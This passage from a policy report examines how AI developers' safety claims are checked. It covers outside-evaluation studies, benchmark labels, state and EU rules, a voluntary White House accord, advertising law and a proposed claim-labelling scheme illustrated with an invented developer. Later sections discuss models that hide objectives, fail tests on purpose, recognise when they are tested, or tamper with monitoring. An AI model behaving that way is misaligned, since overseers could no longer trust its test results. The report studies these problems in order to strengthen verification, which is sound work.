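Outside researchers sometimes study what developers leave out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each one on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the treatment of workers who label data or moderate content. Scores ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the results properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

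The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for research on these subjects, and kept only those that had passed peer review. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail. A developer's report covers a whole model, and it got a zero for every subject it skipped. The scores also measure the amount of detail, not the quality of the tests.

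The study is more useful for showing what outsiders cannot find out. Only about 8 per cent of the developers' reports discussed the workers who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing about them. An outsider can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows whom it employed and what it paid them. Developers are also the only source for much of the information about energy use, and they have become less open about it. Their average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025, although the earlier figure covers only four models.

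Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, "directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is one person's account, but it fits the decline in environmental reporting, which developers had earlier shown they could do.

The study left out joint work with METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute because that work mostly concerned other subjects, such as biological weapons. It therefore does not estimate how often outsiders check claims about dangerous abilities. But the difficulty it describes also applies to claims about company procedure, which outsiders cannot confirm by testing a model.

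Procedural claims are often hard to check even for someone with access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage severe risks. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Many commitments contained phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

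These standards are demanding for a young industry, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would still have scored only 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also judged what companies had written down, so a company with good but undocumented procedures would have scored badly. But missing documentation is also a problem for an outside checker.

### Labels that already exist

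At least one part of the AI industry already uses the word "unverified". The industry consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Under its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may run the tests itself, but the result counts as unverified if the company does not submit its product for review. The company may use the MLPerf name only if it represents its score accurately and follows MLCommons' terms.

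News reports sometimes repeat the "unverified" label from a company's announcement. AIwire (2025), a trade news site, reported that an Nvidia system had produced nearly 900,000 tokens (fragments of text) per second, and in the same sentence called the result an "unverified submission". The phrase is slightly muddled, because MLCommons uses "unverified" for results that a company did not submit for review, but the reporter did keep the warning. This is only one article, and its readers were probably more familiar with benchmarks than most.

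MLCommons has stricter rules for publicising results from AILuminate, its benchmark of how safely AI systems respond, than for publicising speed scores. A chip maker can advertise a speed score that has not been reviewed. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit companies from publicising any result except the official ones that MLCommons publishes, so an AI developer that runs AILuminate privately cannot publicise the result.

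One argument for treating safety scores differently from speed scores is that a buyer who trusts an exaggerated safety score could give a dangerous system to children, while an exaggerated speed score only leaves the buyer with a slow computer. But the ban also keeps accurate results from the public when the developer has not obtained an official test. Bad private results stay hidden too, although few companies would have volunteered them.

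Both rules depend on MLCommons controlling the names. It owns the MLPerf trademark in the United States and other countries and has applied to register AILuminate in the United States, so a company that wants the prestige of either name has a reason to follow the rules. No outside organisation controls the names of developers' private tests, so when xAI reports results on its own set of harmful requests, none can require the company to label them "unverified".

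*Evaluation Cards* gets around this by labelling other people's results after publication, which does not require the developer's permission. Its summary view describes missing data in plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." But the researchers worry that developers could present a high documentation score as proof that a test was good, the same confusion that surrounded the old GRI letters. A more basic limitation is that the labels appear on a separate website, so someone who reads only the developer's system card will never see them.

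## Laws and commitments that ask AI developers who checked their claims

No law described here requires AI developers to mark each safety claim with who checked it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to report how much outsiders were involved in assessing their models' most serious risks. Other laws and pledges require outside checks, but readers learn little or nothing about what the checkers found.

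### California's line about outside evaluators

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and any other steps taken under the developer's safety framework.

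This duty requires developers to disclose checking but not to have anything checked, so "none" is a lawful answer. It also applies to the risk assessments as a group. Suppose a developer assesses its model for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and an outside laboratory works only on the first. The developer could write that "an outside laboratory contributed to our risk assessments" without saying which one.

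SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator" or "extent". It does not require developers to disclose the evaluator's name, what the evaluator could see, who paid, or whether the evaluator agreed with the developer. Google's reference to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)" for Gemini 3 Pro might well satisfy it. The term also covers very different kinds of work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of activities in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system, and developers reporting under the statute need not distinguish between them.

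The duty covers only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The duty probably doesn't cover xAI's figure for how often Grok 4.20 was dishonest, or most claims about bias or toxic language.

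The provision on evaluators applies only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power is not a frontier model under the statute, however capable it is.

SB 53 can still lead indirectly to outside checks. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. If the developer commits in its framework to an outside biology test before every release, skipping the test breaks the law. A developer that commits to outside tests only "where appropriate" faces much less legal risk, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague.

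### False statements and fines

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

A developer that invented an outside review of a weapons claim would almost certainly break the ban. A developer that called a claim "independently tested" after an outsider reran one easy test would be a harder case, because it might argue that the words were literally true and that it believed them. The ban applies no matter who reads the claim, so it protects insurers and journalists as much as customers. In that respect it is broader than most advertising law.

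The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can incur it. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Only California's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty, so a cheated customer or a misquoted evaluator can complain but cannot sue for it.

The Attorney General will rarely be able to tell from a system card that an outside test never took place, but employees might know. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years,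 so an investigator can compare the two versions later.

### New York copies the disclosure and Illinois adds an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the transparency reports the act requires as identical to California's, including the summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. New York therefore also requires developers to disclose outside checking without requiring them to have it done. The state's Department of Financial Services will have an office to oversee the law.

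Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act contained a third-party audit provision that the final law left out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's first signature to December 2025 and the negotiated amendment to March 2026.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. It requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

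LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), says the bill sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Illinois is so far the only one of the three states to require both checking and disclosure of the findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

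An audit of compliance may leave the safety claims unverified. Suppose a developer's framework promises a virology test before each release, and the developer runs the test and concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help. An auditor can confirm that the test took place on time and that the right executive signed the form. The auditor can do this without repeating the test or agreeing with the conclusion. If the developer then printed "independently audited" beside that conclusion, the label would confuse readers as the old GRI marks did.

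### What the EU asks for and what the public sees

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Providers must document "internal and/or external" testing, so they can comply without any outside testing. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request but need not publish it.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to test a model for systemic risks, the code's term for severe, large-scale harms, and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They don't need an outside evaluator if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they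 searched early and found nobody suitable.

Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model, including any reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. That explanation is very close to a verification label, but it goes to a regulator. The public gets a summary, with sensitive material removed, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the code does not specifically require it to name the evaluators or match them to the claims they checked.

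Companies could also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office how it does so.

### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules in 20 such places, including Japan, Brazil, Britain and the EU. Sixteen of them had provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 136 in total. Ninety provisions (66 per cent) included self-assessment as a method, and 30 (22 per cent) allowed for an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

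Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. The rest are guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. Countries that write many guidelines also weigh heavily in the totals. Australia contributes 25 provisions, 13 of them from New South Wales. The 66 per cent figure therefore indicates what officials consider normal, not how many AI claims rest on self-assessment.

Two of the six binding provisions apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. The paper's abstract uses a stricter count, which includes no binding evaluation duty on a developer outside the EU, so it is unclear how much the Korean provision requires in practice.

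Schwab and colleagues found that when governments do mention independent checkers in their rules, they have usually borrowed the idea from another field. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as an ordinary precaution with vendors. Dubai's financial centre certifies AI systems through its data protection commissioner. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

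Several governments have instead set up public institutes to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute does some of the most thorough testing, but it only tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot require companies to change them. Of the bodies in the survey, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Information about the results is also poorly shared. In the related area of risk assessment, fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. If regulators don't receive the assessment, ordinary readers are unlikely to learn who carried it out.

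### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", as deliberately light-touch. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports it as a set of voluntary standards.

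Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside check on the controls, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The outside check is an assessment by "an independent external auditor or evaluator" of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

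An auditor could finish that job without testing any claim in a system card. If a developer's monitoring is supposed to flag attempts to hack other systems, the auditor can check whether it does. The auditor would not have to check whether the model "cannot meaningfully assist" a weapon-maker, unless the developer has made that part of the controls.

The September document gave no dates. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

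The auditors have no deadline to start or finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as describing the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", which is broader but vaguer than checking controls. It is unclear whether METR's existing work at Anthropic and OpenAI would count as the required audit.

It is also unclear what the public will learn from the audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes auditors reporting to the board committee and mentions no promise to publish their findings. Of the December commitments, the companies agreed to announce only the timetable for controls. A company could keep its auditor's name and report private and still do everything it promised. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence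 in the technology, but without publication, that confidence has to rest on the companies' word that the audits went well.

The accord therefore calls for checking without public disclosure, the reverse of California's approach. For companies covered by both, SB 53 may add some disclosure and enforcement to the accord's checks. Under SB 53, a large developer that counted its auditor as an evaluator in a risk assessment would have to report the auditor's involvement, though not the findings. If the developer falsely stated in public that an auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, even though the accord itself has no penalties.

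The document leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress want the government to do more of the checking itself. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

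The first is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The second, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

All three bills would increase checking, and a regulator's approval would itself be informative. But a published approval would apply to the model as a whole, so readers would still need to know which of the developer's claims the regulator had examined. Transformer's comparison of the bills mentions no duty to disclose this for each claim. The bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's and New York's disclosures could continue alongside a federal regulator.

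### Would "independently tested" already be false advertising?

A company can get into trouble under existing law if it sells chatbot subscriptions as "independently tested for safety" when no outsider has tested the chatbot.

In the EU, Directive 2005/29/EC already bans false or deceptive information about the "results and material features of tests or checks" on a product, if that information is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Its blacklist also bans falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product. This would cover an invented endorsement from a named evaluator, whether or not it influenced anybody.

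In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC has long held that a company advertising a particular level of proof must have at least that level. A company that says "tests show" must therefore have tests, and one that says "independently tested" should need to have used an independent tester. The FTC brought a case of this kind against TRUSTe and has since applied the same law to AI. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, allegedly without the evidence to support that claim. A competitor can also sue over false advertising under a separate federal law, the Lanham Act.

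A true but flattering statement is harder to challenge in court. If an outside laboratory spent an afternoon running an easy test, an authority would have to persuade a court that "independently tested" led buyers to expect something more thorough. Both legal systems allow that argument, but there appears to be no reported case on such a claim about a frontier model's safety.

### Why silence is mostly lawful

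Advertising law is much weaker against a developer that makes a safety claim without saying whether anyone checked it. Under Article 7(6), EU law treats silence about checks on consumer reviews as a material omission, but it has no such provision for AI safety claims. An authority would have to use the general rule on omissions and show that average consumers need to know who checked the claim, and that not knowing is likely to change their decision. The second point would be hard to prove, because some notices have had only weak effects on shoppers' choices.

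American law treats half-truths differently from pure silence. In 1984 the FTC ruled on International Harvester, whose tractors could spray burning fuel at farmers who opened the fuel cap. It found that the company's failure to warn them adequately was not deceptive in itself, because a buyer who is told nothing may have formed no particular belief, but that it was unfair given the serious injuries. A missing "self-reported" label on an AI safety claim would rarely cause such directly traceable harm.

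A half-truth is legally riskier for a developer than silence. Suppose a system card opens by praising "extensive testing by outside experts", but those experts never looked at the weapons claim on the next page. The developer has created the false impression that they did and has not corrected it. A cautious lawyer might advise deleting the praise, which would remove the legal problem but leave readers knowing less.

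EU law gives less protection to readers who are not consumers. Directive 2005/29/EC protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so a hospital choosing an AI system cannot rely on it. Directive 2006/114/EC does protect businesses from misleading advertising, including about test results, but it has no rule on omissions like the one for consumers. Member states may go further, and Germany extends its own rule on omissions to business customers. American deception law is less restrictive about whom it protects, since the farmers who bought those tractors were business buyers too.

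Investors have separate protection, which will matter more as developers such as Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against misleading statements to investors prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. A prospectus for new shares must meet stricter requirements.

Journalists, regulators and members of the public who never buy the product have the weakest position under advertising law, which was written for buyers and competitors. A system card may persuade a legislator that a model needs no further scrutiny without influencing any purchase, and it is doubtful that the law would treat that as harm.

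### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Does it require an outside check? | Does it require disclosure of checking? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, unless the developer's own framework promises one | Yes, for catastrophic-risk assessments as a group | Binding since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, as in California | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
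| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Yes, with requirements to publish audit results | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No, the provider may test its own model | To the AI Office on request | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | In full to the AI Office; the public summary need not name evaluators | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
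| White House accord | Yes, of whether internal controls work | No known promise to publish | Voluntary |
| Three federal proposals | Yes, through government evaluations | No claim-by-claim duty in Transformer's comparison | Not law |
| EU and US advertising law | No | No specific duty, but false claims of checking are unlawful | Binding, with weaker protection for readers who are not buyers |

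## How each AI safety claim could be labelled

A useful label shows which model a claim is about, who checked the claim, what they looked at and when. No law or pledge now in force requires all of this for individual claims, but researchers have published designs that include most of it.

### From a claim to a label

Suppose an invented developer, Norrland, writes in the system card for its model Larch 2 that the model poses a low risk of breaking into company networks by itself. Norrland gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 simulated networks, and 12 of the 400 attempts succeeded. It had decided beforehand that up to 40 successes would count as low risk.

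Norrland would begin by listing its claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a "claim inventory" for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim and the material needed to evaluate it. Norrland's sentence needs two entries, one for the score (12 out of 400) and one for the conclusion (low risk), because an outsider may check one and not the other. The proposal also includes a rule that would suit system cards. A paper that reports any test of certain dangerous abilities needs an inventory whatever the test found, so authors can't avoid one by declining to draw a conclusion.

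Next, Norrland specifies the model version and the test conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the exact version, the test environment, the tools, the scoring method and any known uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues point out that an unchanged model can become riskier when a developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Norrland therefore records that it tested Larch 2.0 with safeguards off, access to a command line and two hours per attempt.

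Norrland then gives each entry the status that fits: independently reproduced, third-party checked or, if no outside body has looked at it, self-reported.

For any outside check, the label also lists the evaluator's name, what it examined, what it could not see, who chose and paid it, and whether it agreed with the claim. The evaluator should approve the wording, because otherwise readers have to rely on Norrland's account of the check.

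Finally, the label needs a date and a condition for withdrawal. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material. A simple rule would be to suspend a label whenever the developer changes something named on it, until the evaluator confirms that the change doesn't matter. For example, a new hacking tool would suspend the label on Norrland's network test, but a new colour scheme for the chat window would not.

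Software could keep checking whether a label is still valid, which readers will not do. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes versioned, machine-readable "nutrition labels" for AI. These labels cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, but the same format could carry a verification status and alert a hospital's purchasing system when a developer withdraws it.

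### One claim with three labels

If nobody outside the company has looked at the test, Norrland's label could read:

> **Self-reported.** Nobody outside Norrland has checked this score or the conclusion that the risk is low. Our staff tested Larch 2.0, with safeguards off, on 2–6 November 2026.

Now suppose Norrland gives its records to an invented evaluator, Harbour Lab:

> **Third-party checked.** Harbour Lab read our full test records, picked 50 of the 400 attempts at random and rescored them. It did not run the model. It agreed with our scoring but thinks two hours per attempt is too short to show that the risk is low. Norrland chose and paid Harbour Lab. The check covered Larch 2.0 and is dated 20 November 2026.

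This label's status sounds better than the first label's, but its contents give readers more reason to worry, so it must include the evaluator's opinion. It also matters that the 50 attempts were chosen at random. If Norrland had misjudged 20 of the 400 attempts, a random 50 would include at least one of those errors about 94 per cent of the time, whereas 50 picked by Norrland might include none.

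In the third case, Harbour Lab runs the test itself:

> **The score was independently reproduced, but the conclusion is self-reported.** Harbour Lab ran the same test on Larch 2.0 with its own staff and without seeing our results. It counted 17 successes in 400 attempts, and we counted 12. It did not assess whether these results mean the risk is low. Norrland chose and paid Harbour Lab. Date: 27 November 2026.

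The two counts differ, but if the attempts are independent, a gap of five or more would arise by chance about one time in three. The evaluator and the developer should agree before the test on how large a gap they will tolerate, because afterwards both may be tempted to call any result close enough.

In January, Norrland lets Larch 2 run for two days without stopping. The test allowed only two hours, so the label changes again:

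> **Label withdrawn on 14 January 2027.** Larch 2 can now work for much longer than it could in the test. Nobody outside Norrland has checked the claim under the new conditions.

The old label should remain available with its date, so that an insurer who relied on it in December can show what it said.

### Hard cases

If an evaluator runs the developer's own test and gets the same score, the score counts as "reproduced", even if the test is poor. The conclusion drawn from the score keeps its previous status. If the developer's staff run the test while the evaluator watches, the score counts only as "third-party checked".

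An evaluator that only reads the report can check the reasoning but not whether the numbers are right. Norrland's conclusion would then be labelled "third-party checked (reasoning only)" and its score would stay "self-reported". A claim counts as third-party checked only if the evaluator has stated its findings, so sending out a report and getting no reply is not enough.

If an evaluator repeats only part of a test, the label should give the fraction repeated and who chose that part, such as "reproduced for 10 of 40 networks, chosen by Harbour Lab". Partial replication can be a sensible use of money, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The label should also give the reason for the choice, since results chosen because they looked doubtful are not a fair sample of the rest.

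A check on an earlier version of a model should count only for that version. For example, outside evaluators tested a predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro, so a claim about the released model would be labelled self-reported, with a note that outsiders had checked an earlier version. The evaluator could extend its finding to the new model after confirming that the differences don't matter for that claim, but the developer should not make that decision alone.

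Suppose Harbour Lab had counted 60 successes, well above both Norrland's count of 12 and its limit of 40. Harbour Lab ran the test itself but got a different result, so "independently reproduced" would be wrong. The label should read "third-party checked: not reproduced" and give both scores so that readers can see the disagreement. The evaluator and the developer may later find an innocent cause, such as a different time limit, and update the label.

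An outsider can check a claim about company procedure, such as "our safety committee approved the release", by reading the minutes and interviewing committee members. No test can confirm it, so the highest status it can reach is "third-party checked". The label could add "no test applies" so that a developer does not look worse for lacking a status that nobody could obtain.

Outside experts sometimes design a test for a developer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and distinguishes it from assessing the developer's claims. If Norrland's staff run the test and interpret the results, any claim based on those results is self-reported, regardless of who designed the test.

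### How published designs compare

Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit can give. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more audits, but they are unusually frank about what audits at each of their four AI Assurance Levels can miss.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | Testers found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
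| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to models | The developer's own tests gave the same results again, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; access to all models, staff and decisions | The developer has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
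| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could each cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

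All four levels would count as "third-party checked", so that status alone does not show the large difference in depth between them. But the levels describe audits of systems and whole companies, so a level 2 audit may repeat some of a developer's tests and leave out the one a reader cares about. Adding an assurance level to a claim's label would therefore be useful if the auditor had examined that claim. Most readers will not know what "AAL-2" means, so the label should also say in plain words what the auditor did.

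The Frontier Model Forum classifies checks by purpose. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own work by repeating a test, reviewing its design, or following the argument from results to conclusion. In "robustness" assessments, outsiders use different methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. For Larch 2, confirmation could mean rerunning the 40 simulated networks, while a robustness assessment might involve building new ones and giving the model better tools.

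If Harbour Lab designed its own, harder test, the result could support Norrland's conclusion better than an exact repetition of the original test. But it would be labelled only "third-party checked", which sounds less impressive than "independently reproduced". Adding "using its own methods" to the label would partly correct this. Developers should also avoid showing the statuses as one, two and three stars.

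Vishwarupe and colleagues grade claims by who can see the evidence. Under their proposal, each accepted paper would carry one of three labels:

- "Publicly Reproducible" means that the authors have published enough for anyone to rerun the test.
- "Confidentially Reviewed" means that publishing the evidence would be risky, so a panel or approved auditor has examined it in private.
- "Restricted Claim" means that not even a confidential reviewer could see the evidence. Authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

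The label "publicly reproducible" is easy to confuse with "independently reproduced", but a claim with that label stays self-reported until an outsider checks it. A confidentially reviewed claim would be third-party checked, and a restricted claim would normally be self-reported. A system card could usefully show both who can see the evidence and who has checked it.

The proposal also has an enforcement mechanism that system cards lack. NeurIPS could request revisions, weaken a claim's standing or reject a paper. But the trial would cover at most five papers a year, each taking the panel a total of 40 to 60 hours, and a long system card could contain more claims than all five papers combined.

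### Checking evidence that the public cannot see

Norrland may have good reason not to publish its simulated networks, since they could help attackers. Under the NeurIPS proposal, reviewers would read such material on a secure system that logs their access and does not let them keep copies. They would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tests a model on 2,400 prompts about weapons and concludes that it is below a danger threshold. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope but lists three problems. First, the AI that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8 per cent of a sample, and the developer ignored this when comparing the result with the threshold. If that rate held for all the prompts, about 190 scores would be doubtful, which could matter a great deal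 if the model was near the threshold. Second, the test did not let the model use tools as an agent. Third, nobody had examined whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. The public can learn all this without seeing the prompts.

Signed records address the narrower worry that somebody changed the results after the test. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current reports are unsigned, so anyone who handles one could edit it. The paper says independent auditing requires at least a way to confirm that results match the test and the agent.

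*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes a working system in which a program monitors the test run and records the code, settings, output and computer's activity. The program then calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. An outside service receives only the hash and signs it with a secret key that the researcher never holds. Anyone can later use a public key to confirm that the record is unaltered.

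The record also includes the number of runs. If Norrland ran its test six times under the program and published the best result, readers could see that there had been six runs, but not any that Norrland carried out without the program. A signature also doesn't show that the test was any good. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed the program false information, and someone who steals the signing key can sign anything. Keita and Homan acknowledge these limits and argue that their system still makes cheating harder, because a researcher can currently invent a result with just a text editor.

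A valid signature may also belong to a record of the wrong model. In a small experiment, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) changed the part of a record that represented the model. The signature remained valid, and only a comparison with the expected record revealed the change. Anyone checking Norrland's signature therefore needs to know which record belongs to Larch 2.0.

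Secure hardware can protect the developer's and the auditor's secrets during the test. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose contents even the operating system cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, in which the environment produces a signed report of the software it is running. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used such an environment for AI safety tests. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed result tied to that model, test code and data. Neither side sees the other's files, and users can later confirm that they are talking to the tested model.

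The prototype was expensive and slow. Running a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times appears to leave out the extra cost of the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses secure graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried a similar approach, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

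Neither a signature nor secure hardware changes a claim's status by itself. If Norrland runs its own test and gets the record signed, the score is still self-reported, although readers can be more confident that Norrland didn't edit it. Evaluators also need test questions that the developer has not seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could earn a valid cryptographic certificate for over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit's data and still score below 30 per cent on fresh data.

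### Claims about what a model may be hiding

Some safety claims may be impossible to verify by testing a model's behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is true of claims that a model has no hidden objectives or would not deceive its overseers. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested gives the same answers as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind would not tell them apart.

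They accept that behavioural tests work well for other claims. One successful break-in proves that Larch 2 can break into a network. Proving that a model can't do something is harder. If all 400 attempts had failed, Norrland could say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate was below about 0.75 per cent, but only under the same conditions. A more skilful tester might do better, and a model might fail on purpose.

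The argument is sound if "verify" means "prove", but tests can still provide evidence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. By Bayes' rule, a pass reduces that chance to about 1 per cent if the test detects 80 per cent of hidden objectives. If models with hidden objectives always recognise the test and behave well, it detects none and the chance stays at 5 per cent. But nobody knows the test's detection rate for a real model.

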